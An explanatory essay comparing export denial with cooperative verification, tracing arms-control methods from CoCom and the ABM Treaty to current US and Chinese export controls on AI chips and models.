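# Technology denial and cooperative verification in arms control and AI

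## Limiting a rival's technology with and without its consent

A state can limit a rival's dangerous technology in two broad ways. It can refuse to export the technology and then monitor the rival from outside with satellites and intelligence services, or the two states can agree on limits and accept checks on themselves. States have long used both methods for nuclear weapons and missiles. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States already restricts exports of the specialised chips used to train and run models, but limits agreed between states and checked by inspectors exist only as proposals.

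Suppose that a data centre holds 10,000 advanced AI chips and a foreign government wants to find this out. Without the host country's consent, and if the chips fell under its own export rules, it could check the seller's licence application, which names the buyer and the quantity. It could also study satellite images, which might show a large building, rows of cooling units and waste heat. From these, analysts could estimate the site's electricity use and then, roughly, the number of chips. Alternatively, the host country could declare the chips under an agreement and let inspectors compare the list with the racks.

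All three methods might give the same number, but each is prone to a different error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that American licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, so chips that the buyer resold last year would still be counted. The satellite estimate has a wide margin of error, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that a state could disguise a data centre as another kind of facility that uses a lot of power. A declaration can be accurate about this site but omit another.

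The licence files are a by-product of *export denial*, in which a state licenses and refuses exports to keep goods or knowledge from another state without its agreement. The Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) describes denial as an ongoing contest in which countries use supply chains as tools and the target may respond by building its own industry. Denial usually aims to increase one side's power relative to a rival's, so the rival has little reason to consent. During the Cold War, according to CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, American export controls mainly served to maximise the military, economic and technological power of the United States and its allies compared with the communist countries.

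The satellite images are an example of *national technical means* (NTM), a state's own ways of observing another from outside, which also include seismic sensors and signals intelligence. The phrase comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on nuclear policy, the treaty's drafters deliberately left it undefined. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, because a state can use them with little or no access to the suspected country. This is a reasonable way to sort methods by feasibility, but it groups an exporter's trade records with spy satellites.

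The declaration and the inspectors are part of *cooperative verification*, which means checking compliance with an agreement by methods the inspected state has accepted in advance. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* distinguishes this from national technical means (NTM). The United States and Russia would run their satellites and radars even without a treaty because they want the intelligence, whereas on-site inspections take place only under a treaty.

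The same instrument can check on a rival with or without its consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a US–Russian nuclear agreement that would rely on satellites instead of on-site visits. Each side would open its missile silo doors when the other's satellites passed overhead, to show whether there were missiles inside. Each country would use the satellites it already flies, and the agreement would add the other side's promise to open its silos to them.

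### Why governments watch the chips

Most proposals for monitoring AI concentrate on *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons: compute is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Developers need it to build the most capable models, and the amount they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because the chips are housed in large buildings. A government can withhold a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of some data or an algorithm can make another. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. A chip count also shows the most computing a site can do. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second,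 and training uses 40% of that capacity. The site delivers 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second, so a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about the size of the largest in 2024 according to Wasil and colleagues, would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would take about 290 days.

The chip count is limited evidence because it does not show whether the chips trained a model or served customers, and because a developer can rent chips in another jurisdiction, which the Board lists as a workaround. The supply chain also becomes less concentrated after chips leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald describe a handful of major distributors supplying a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, and an exporter's records become hard to follow at that stage.

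### Five questions to ask of any check

Two terms help in comparing measures. The *constrained state* is the state whose capability a measure aims to limit. The *checked party* is the state, company or site that must answer questions or admit inspectors. The constrained state may or may not be the checked party.

1. **Is the checked party also the constrained state?** Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, it was, and in both directions. In the treaty's first 11 months American inspectors made 16 inspections at Russian facilities and Russian inspectors made 17 at American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Export controls often separate the two, because the buyer under examination may be in a country that nobody is trying to limit.

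2. **Has the constrained state agreed?** China has not agreed to the American chip controls. When Congress moved to put three new export measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. There are awkward cases in between. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on a state and send people to check them, as it did with its weapons commissions in Iraq, and consent under that sort of pressure is not the consent of a state that negotiated its own treaty.

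3. **Which law gives the power to check?** For exported chips it is the exporter's own law. One of the three measures is the Chip Security Act. In the version that a member of Congress offered in June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, it would empower the US Commerce Secretary to verify the ownership and location of chips abroad, and it would exempt chips inside the United States. A treaty inspector's authority comes from the treaty, and normally runs both ways. NTM need no grant of access, although treaties may regulate them. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, quotes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's requirement that each party use its NTM consistently with international law.

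4. **Who receives the information, and can both sides test it?** Under the Huizenga text the Commerce Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and could require firms in the supply chain to provide the data. A foreign government that disputed an entry would have no treaty right to examine it. Intelligence has a similar weakness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a state may be able to gather it alone, but that third parties find it harder to verify. This matters most when one government accuses another and has to persuade everyone else.

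5. **What follows a breach?** Export law punishes companies and people. US officials can impose civil penalties on foreign resellers unilaterally, Avellar and Grunewald explain, while criminal cases go through indictment and extradition. A suspected treaty violation is a dispute between governments. The Congressional Research Service describes the usual steps: the accusing state raises its concern, often in a forum that the treaty provides, and if the violation continues it may adjust its own forces or, in the extreme, abandon the treaty.

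The answers can be mixed. A government might agree to let a supplier inspect what it buys and get no right to inspect anything in return. The question of consent is probably the most important, and it is also the easiest to get wrong, because at least one party has usually consented to some part of the arrangement.

### A buyer's consent and a state's consent

Exporters have long attached inspections to sales. John Harvey, a Stanford arms control researcher, described the American practice in a 1992 briefing, *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues* (Harvey, 1994). The Commerce Department could refuse an export, allow it freely, or allow it on conditions. If it set conditions, the recipient stated how it would use the item, agreed not to divert or resell it without authorisation, and accepted inspections.

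AI chips now have a commercial version of this. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the chip designer Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, firms that rent out AI computing, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits.

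If the invented data centre were in a third country and such a firm owned it, the firm would accept the terms and install the software to get the chips. Its consent might be genuine. But the measure is meant to stop chips from reaching China, which has signed nothing. Because the checked party is the firm and the constrained state is China, the firm's consent is not evidence of what China would accept.

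A firm can offer much less than a state can. It can let inspectors into its own building and report on the chips it bought, but it cannot open data centres it does not own, declare how many chips the country holds, or promise that its government will admit inspectors next year. A state can do these things, including for chips that its own industry made and no foreign exporter licensed. The firm gets hardware in return. A state that accepts inspection under an arms control treaty normally gets limits on its rival and a way to check them, which is why it might tolerate foreign inspectors at its military sites.

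Enforcement in a third country may also depend on that country's government. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between the US and foreign governments, since it would require company records and perhaps inspections abroad. Local law may also cause difficulties, so Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Secretary clarify how the rules apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws. Enforcement would be easier if the host government agreed, but it would still lack China's consent.

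### Two uses of the word "verification"

Policy writers use "verification" for both kinds of check. Avellar and Grunewald define it as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. Baker and colleagues, writing about international agreements, define it as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". In the first sense, an American official might visit the invented data centre to check that none of its 10,000 chips had gone to China. In the second, inspectors might visit because its government had declared the chips under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes verification of the second kind. Its parties would gather their AI chips into declared facilities and accept monitoring there.

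The overlap is older than AI, and there are some good reasons for it. In 1992, Harvey judged export checks by whether they could detect a militarily significant diversion in time to react, which is nearly the standard the United States has applied to arms control treaties. A United Nations panel of government experts (2007) included export controls in a "broader concept" of verification. It could do so because Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to maintain export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Checking whether a state has such controls therefore tests whether it is meeting an international obligation, whereas the American rules on AI chips rest on American law.

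The word causes more trouble when it hides that difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of hardware controls, lists chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls together as mechanisms that "verify and enforce compliance" with international AI agreements. An export ban could help enforce such an agreement, for example if members refused to supply a state that broke it, but the refusal would reveal very little about whether a member was complying.

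Avellar and Grunewald suggest that tools developed for export enforcement could later help monitor international agreements. This seems technically plausible, since reading a serial number is the same task in both cases, but permission to read it would have to be negotiated with the other state. The narrower term *end-use check* avoids ambiguity when the exporting state visits or makes inquiries to confirm that a licensed item is located and used as the licence requires.

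## How export denial works, from CoCom to AI chips

An end-use check, which involves visiting the buyer, comes late in the export-control procedure, after a government has decided which goods to control and an exporter has applied for permission to ship them. For example, an American company might want to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. Under the American rules in force in December 2026, the sale would involve a control list, a licence application, an end-user statement from the buyer, a decision on the licence, rules on resale, possibly an end-use check and, if someone broke the rules, a penalty.

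### From the control list to the penalty

The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes. Advanced AI chips appear there under the code 3A090. Whether a chip falls under that code depends mainly on its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The code covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones, so this sale needs a licence. The Chinese government can read the list because it is public, but American law does not entitle that government to any information from the later steps.

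The exporter then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) lists what an application for China must contain for BIS to consider it on its merits. The exporter must give the chip's specifications and the number already shipped to American customers. It must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. It must also describe how the buyer will secure the building and screen its own customers, and name any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other listed places, or whose parent companies are. The Shanghai cloud company rents its chips to others, so the American supplier would in effect be giving the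 US government a list of the cloud company's Chinese customers.

For most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the Chinese buyer also needs an *end-user statement* from China's commerce ministry, the only document in the license application that the Chinese government issues. The buyer tells the ministry what it is buying and why, and promises not to divert the goods. The buyer then gives the statement to the exporter to support the application.

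BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before it approves or refuses the sale, and it may attach conditions. It reviews applications to sell H200s to China case by case. For faster chips it applies a *presumption of denial*, which means the exporter should expect a refusal. BIS tells the exporter the outcome, and the exporter tells the buyer. Before an approved shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than described in the application.

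The chips remain under American jurisdiction after delivery. If the Shanghai company wanted to sell them to another firm, in China or abroad, it would need permission from BIS and would have to identify the new buyer. American officials may also carry out an end-use check, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive, and report the result to BIS.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the Shanghai sale would be worth $30 million, and the civil penalty could reach $60 million. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods, which may be the greater threat to a foreign buyer with no assets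 in the United States.

### How far American law reaches

The 2018 act authorises BIS to keep the control list, require licences, and prohibit unlicensed exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within them. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments before adopting it. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. A state that limited chips by treaty could not change its partner's obligations overnight, and if it could, the partner would have less reason to sign.

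Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods leaving American ports would miss a large part of the trade. Two rules extend American export law to foreign-made products. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few destinations. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a foreign product with no American parts can still be covered if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, to impair the ability of "destinations or entities of concern" to produce advanced chips themselves.

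These rules work because so few chip factories can do without American tools. They also mean that a company in Taiwan or the Netherlands may need the US government's permission for a sale that its own government allows. This kind of extraterritorial control has caused friction for decades. America's partners in CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War, always opposed it.

### Arrangements among suppliers

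Refusing to export a product achieves little if another country will sell it. Exporting states have therefore formed four groups to coordinate their lists of controlled goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test and covers nuclear materials and equipment. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, covers chemical and biological materials. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 focuses on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, including electronics and computers.

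In all four, the members agree on lists by consensus, and each applies them through its own licensing law. None of the four is a treaty, and none has inspectors. Members do tell each other about the sales they refuse, so a supplier considering a sale can find out that another member has already turned the buyer down. The buyer's government does not take part in that exchange unless it is a member.

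Membership also limits what the groups can do about AI. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, where decisions require consensus, so it could veto a common control on AI chips. The United States introduced its chip controls on its own in 2022, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment under their national laws.

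### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had a more definite target, the communist countries. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from them, and closed it in March 1994. By then its 17 members were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members had to submit their most sensitive proposals to sell listed items to the Soviet bloc to the committee in Paris, where any other member could object.

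CoCom ran for 44 years without a treaty. *Elements of a New Response*, a National Academies study of American export controls written at the end of the Cold War, attributed CoCom's relative effectiveness to its narrow focus on named countries and goods, a security interest that all members shared, and a consensus rule that gave each member influence.

Enforcement was weak. Each government policed its own exporters, and the National Academies found that government resources for licensing, investigation and punishment "vary starkly". The best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied a Soviet shipyard with machine tools and controllers for shaping propellers. Toshiba Machine had described the tools to the Japanese authorities as simpler models. An employee of a trading firm involved in the sale exposed it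 by writing to CoCom. American officials believed that the tools had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though others disputed how much. Licensing officers rely on the applicant's description of the goods, which is presumably why BIS now wants a laboratory to test AI chips before they leave the United States.

Countries outside CoCom were another gap in the controls. From 1984 the members asked European neutrals and industrialising countries in Asia to adopt similar controls, and the United States threatened to restrict high-technology exports to those that refused. The National Academies called the threat "hollow" and supported this with licensing statistics. In 1989 American officials rejected 3 of 1,297 applications for exports to Singapore, which had signed a memorandum on controls, and 12 of 4,972 for Taiwan, which had no formal agreement. Both rates are about 0.2%. Rejection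 rates are a crude measure, since exporters may not apply when they expect a rejection, but they suggest that countries faced little penalty for not signing an agreement.

As the Soviet bloc broke up, support for the embargo weakened. In June 1990 CoCom's members removed 30 entries from the industrial list and agreed to draw up a much shorter "core list" by early 1991. They also began to discuss the conditions for approving sales of the remaining items. The National Academies wanted CoCom to go further, from denying civilian sales to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe by default to approving them unless the risk was unacceptable. Under this proposal, buyers would promise not to resell the goods or put them to military use, and inspectors would visit selected sites, sometimes without warning. The inspectors might come from the exporting government, a joint CoCom team, the exporting company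 or a certified private firm. The National Academies thought that CoCom might learn from the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

This proposal would have brought CoCom closer to cooperative verification, because Soviet buyers would have accepted inspectors as a condition of sale. But the Soviet Union would have had no say in what went on the list and no right to carry out inspections of its own. CoCom dissolved before anyone could learn whether such a system would work on a large scale.

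### The Maryland typology

Drawing on this history, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), security researchers at the University of Maryland's CISSM, distinguish four approaches to newer technologies in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The first three are forms of denial. *Unilateral access denial* tries to preserve an American monopoly. *Allies versus adversaries* shares technology with friendly countries to strengthen them against rivals, as CoCom's members did. In *suppliers against seekers*, the states that have a dangerous technology decide together what is safe to sell, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The fourth approach, *cooperative management*, lets countries develop and trade a technology under agreed rules on its use, with safeguards to show that they are complying.

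They judge that Cold War controls on advanced conventional technology had "limited success", and that later controls on weapons of mass destruction slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and encouraged those states to build their own industries. Cooperative management of nuclear technology was weaker than some governments wanted, but it lasted longer and worked better than denial.

Cooperative management may have a better record partly because it dealt with easier problems. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear exports because neither wanted more states, including its own allies, to get nuclear weapons. CoCom had the harder task of holding back the Soviet Union itself, which had no reason to help. Delaying a Soviet weapon by five years could also have benefited CoCom's members, even if the Soviet Union eventually got it.

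Gallagher and colleagues think denial can work for hardware with few suppliers, because those suppliers are a chokepoint. They write that efforts to deny access to something that is almost entirely software are "likely to fail", and they expect controls to lose force as a technology spreads. By these criteria, AI chips are a much better target than AI models, and American policy has mostly followed that logic.

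### American chip rules since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that they applied to advanced chips and computers, and to chipmaking and supercomputing. At first, a chip was restricted only if it reached two limits, one on speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second on the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the speed, slowed the connections and sold the resulting A800 and H800 chips in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and added a test of *performance density*, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stopped buyers from getting around the speed limit by combining many small, fast chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now falls under the strictest category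 if its density is 5.92 or more.

The same revision based the licence requirement on who owned the buyer as well as where the buyer was. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even if it puts them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a later rule had left some exporters in doubt.

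That later rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the *weights* of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS intended to give access to countries and firms that accepted certain security measures. In the Maryland terms, this was an allies-versus-adversaries policy with conditions for the allies. Industry and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

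Policy towards China itself then loosened. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but by that summer it had agreed to grant them. In January 2026 it made exports of the H200, which is several times faster, possible too. The rule of November 2026 tightened access for Chinese companies that use chips in other countries. The table shows the resulting position.

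| Transaction | Limit | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X or slower controlled chips, shipped from the United States to a user in China | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case by case, if the exporter provides the certifications |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, to a user in China | At or above either limit | Presumption of denial |
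| An H200 to a Chinese company's site outside China | Any quantity | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for a data centre outside China that rents computing to Chinese companies | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total for such customers | Licence required |

The second and third rows have different purposes. The limit in the second keeps the best chips out of China. Under the third, oddly, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This may be because the January rule was a narrow exception to older restrictions, and BIS wrote it only for direct exports from the United States. Congress may narrow the exception further. In early December 2026 it was moving to pass a law banning sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

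The fourth row closes a gap that BIS itself had left open. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

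Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS still regulates the movement of chips and does not license the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. At 16,000 TPP per chip, the limit equals 750 chips, so the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips would exceed it by renting more than 7.5% of them to Chinese customers. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among sites that it runs as one network, and the *de minimis* rule provides no exemption.

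Data centres that were already over the limit have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable. The rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they could be diverted to China, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

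The new rule gives BIS more information than the old ones did, because a data centre must now know where its customers' parent companies are before it or its supplier can tell whether a licence is needed. It also puts more of the burden on countries that the controls aren't meant to limit. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers must now wait for an American licence, because other buyers in Malaysia might resell their chips.

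### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has started to use the same method. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Comments closed on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must register each transfer of a listed technology with the commerce ministry in advance, stating the recipient, country, use and price. As in the American system, this information goes to the exporting government.

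The list is much older than the AI dispute. The ministry has revised it repeatedly since 2001 under the Foreign Trade Law. CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), shows that a July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. China also restricts exports to particular buyers. In June 2026, it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

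According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the export of a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The invented data centre would need about 290 days to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The draft would prohibit all exports of models trained on what Chinese law classes as "core" national data, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers design methods for AI chips with stacked components.

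Large exceptions limit the draft's effect. It exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so foreigners could still use the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed two trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds that size but is closed, so it would not qualify. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation that foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

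That leaves mostly the transfer of unpublished technology and the sale of companies that own it. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026. The ministry's spokesperson gave other reasons in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), saying that the revision targets no particular country, follows international practice, and would help to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. These aims are compatible with protecting a technological lead. A ban on exporting tools that write malicious code fits the ministry's account, whereas a limit that depends on being in the world's top ten seems designed to protect a lead.

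By the Maryland criteria, China has chosen a harder target than the United States has. American officials control a physical product made in a handful of factories, while Chinese officials would have to control knowledge that an engineer can carry or send, in an industry that publishes much of its best work. Chinese officials do have more power over the people and companies involved, as the Manus case showed.

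### The 2004 understanding on end-use visits

American export law can make a visit a condition of a licence, but American officials still need China's permission to enter a building in Shanghai. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and the Chinese commerce ministry exchanged letters setting out a procedure for these visits, known as the End-Use Visit Understanding. The American side sends the ministry a request, the ministry arranges the visit with the company, and Chinese officials accompany the American visitors.

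This lets the ministry decide whether and when a visit takes place. During the COVID-19 pandemic many checks did not happen. In February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List because it could not confirm that they were legitimate buyers. Exporters supplying a listed company face extra paperwork and cannot use the usual licence exceptions. BIS added 31 more organisations that October and set deadlines for checks. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would move to put the company on the Entity List, which brings much stricter licensing.

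Visits then resumed. BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in December 2022 and 27 in August 2023, after completing checks on them. The deadlines probably helped, since the ministry had a reason to protect its companies' supplies. But China also abandoned its strict pandemic rules in December 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from American pressure.

Even a completed visit provides only modest evidence. The company knows the visitors are coming, a problem the National Academies hoped to avoid with unannounced inspections. An official can count 1,000 H200s in their racks but cannot tell who rented them last month. The visits also concern goods the buyer obtained openly, since smuggled chips have no licence or end-user statement to lead an inspector to them.

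The understanding is an unusual mixture of denial and consent. The export limits constrain China, and the visits check Chinese companies, but the Chinese government has agreed only to the visits and not to the limits they help enforce. It gets no visits to American companies in return, but its own firms keep their access to American goods. That incentive weakens as the United States blocks more of the goods they want to buy.

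## What a state can learn on its own: national technical means

If China stopped admitting American officials to its data centres, the United States could still photograph the buildings from orbit, intercept radio signals and recruit informants. With national technical means (NTM), the observing state decides where to look and keeps the information it collects. The first US–Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons gave neither side a right to send inspectors, so they relied on these methods.

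### Satellites, seismometers and radio receivers

Imaging satellites are best at recording things that are large and slow to build, such as missile silos, radars and shipyards. The detail in an image depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used free European images with ten-metre pixels to follow the clearing of a building site, but recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify equipment. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and infrared sensors measure heat, but neither shows what is under a roof.

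Seismic stations record the vibrations from underground nuclear tests. Analysts compare the waves that pass through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface, because an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. They can roughly estimate the explosive yield from the strength of the signal, which also depends on the type of rock. A state might hide a small test among earthquakes and mining blasts, especially if it muffled the explosion in a large cavity.

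Radio receivers can pick up communications, radar emissions and *telemetry*, the measurements that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test flight. A foreign government can use telemetry to estimate how fast a missile burns fuel and how much weight it can carry. Encryption hides most of this information, so SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, prohibited encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification. Complaining about a breach was awkward because naming the encrypted channel would reveal that the government had been reading it.

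### The treaty clauses that protected observation

A state controls the airspace above its territory but not outer space, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty leaves free for all states to use. The United States therefore needed no permission to fly a satellite over Siberia, whereas the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 had violated Soviet airspace. The same distinction applies to monitoring AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures of a data centre than satellites can, but that the host state can refuse to let them fly over. Some other methods break the target state's laws. For example, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could estimate a data centre's electricity use from grid records obtained through espionage.

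The right to look from space did not oblige anyone to stay visible, and a government could have put a roof over its silos. According to a State Department account that Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces, intensive research went into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, adopted a solution in Article XII:

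- Each party would use its NTM to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's NTM when the other used them in that manner.
- Neither would use deliberate concealment that impeded verification by NTM.

The two countries signed the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on the same day, and its Article V contains the same obligations (reprinted in *1972 SALT I*, 1972). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they verified that agreement with satellites rather than people on the ground.

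The clauses did not protect a spy plane in Soviet airspace, because the flight would have broken international law. They also did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already assembled submarines indoors could keep doing so, but a new cover intended to hide a silo would have been a violation. Article XIII created a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise suspicions and the other could volunteer information.

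Each country still ran its own satellites and kept its own pictures. But each was now obliged not to hide what the treaties limited, so a unilateral practice had become part of an agreed system. The use of NTM therefore does not show that a state is practising denial. An American satellite could have photographed a missile silo and then, on the same orbit, a factory that CoCom was trying to keep from getting Western machine tools. The Soviet Union had agreed to limit its missile launchers and not to hide them from satellites, but it had made no agreement about the factory.

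Negotiators also wrote rules that states could check from photographs. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, and a large radar deep inside a country could help guide their interceptors. A photograph shows where a radar stands and which way it faces, but not how a government intends to use it. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

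### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes the dispute that followed. The radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was about 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. Construction had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, so American intelligence had missed it for a year or more, perhaps because it had no reason to search the region closely.

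The Soviet government did not deny that the radar existed, but said it was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. An agreed statement attached to the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, restricted powerful radars of this type but exempted those used for tracking objects in outer space or as NTM. The satellite images had settled where the radar was and which way it faced, but the legal argument was about its purpose. Soviet delegates also said that nobody could judge compliance until the radar was operating.

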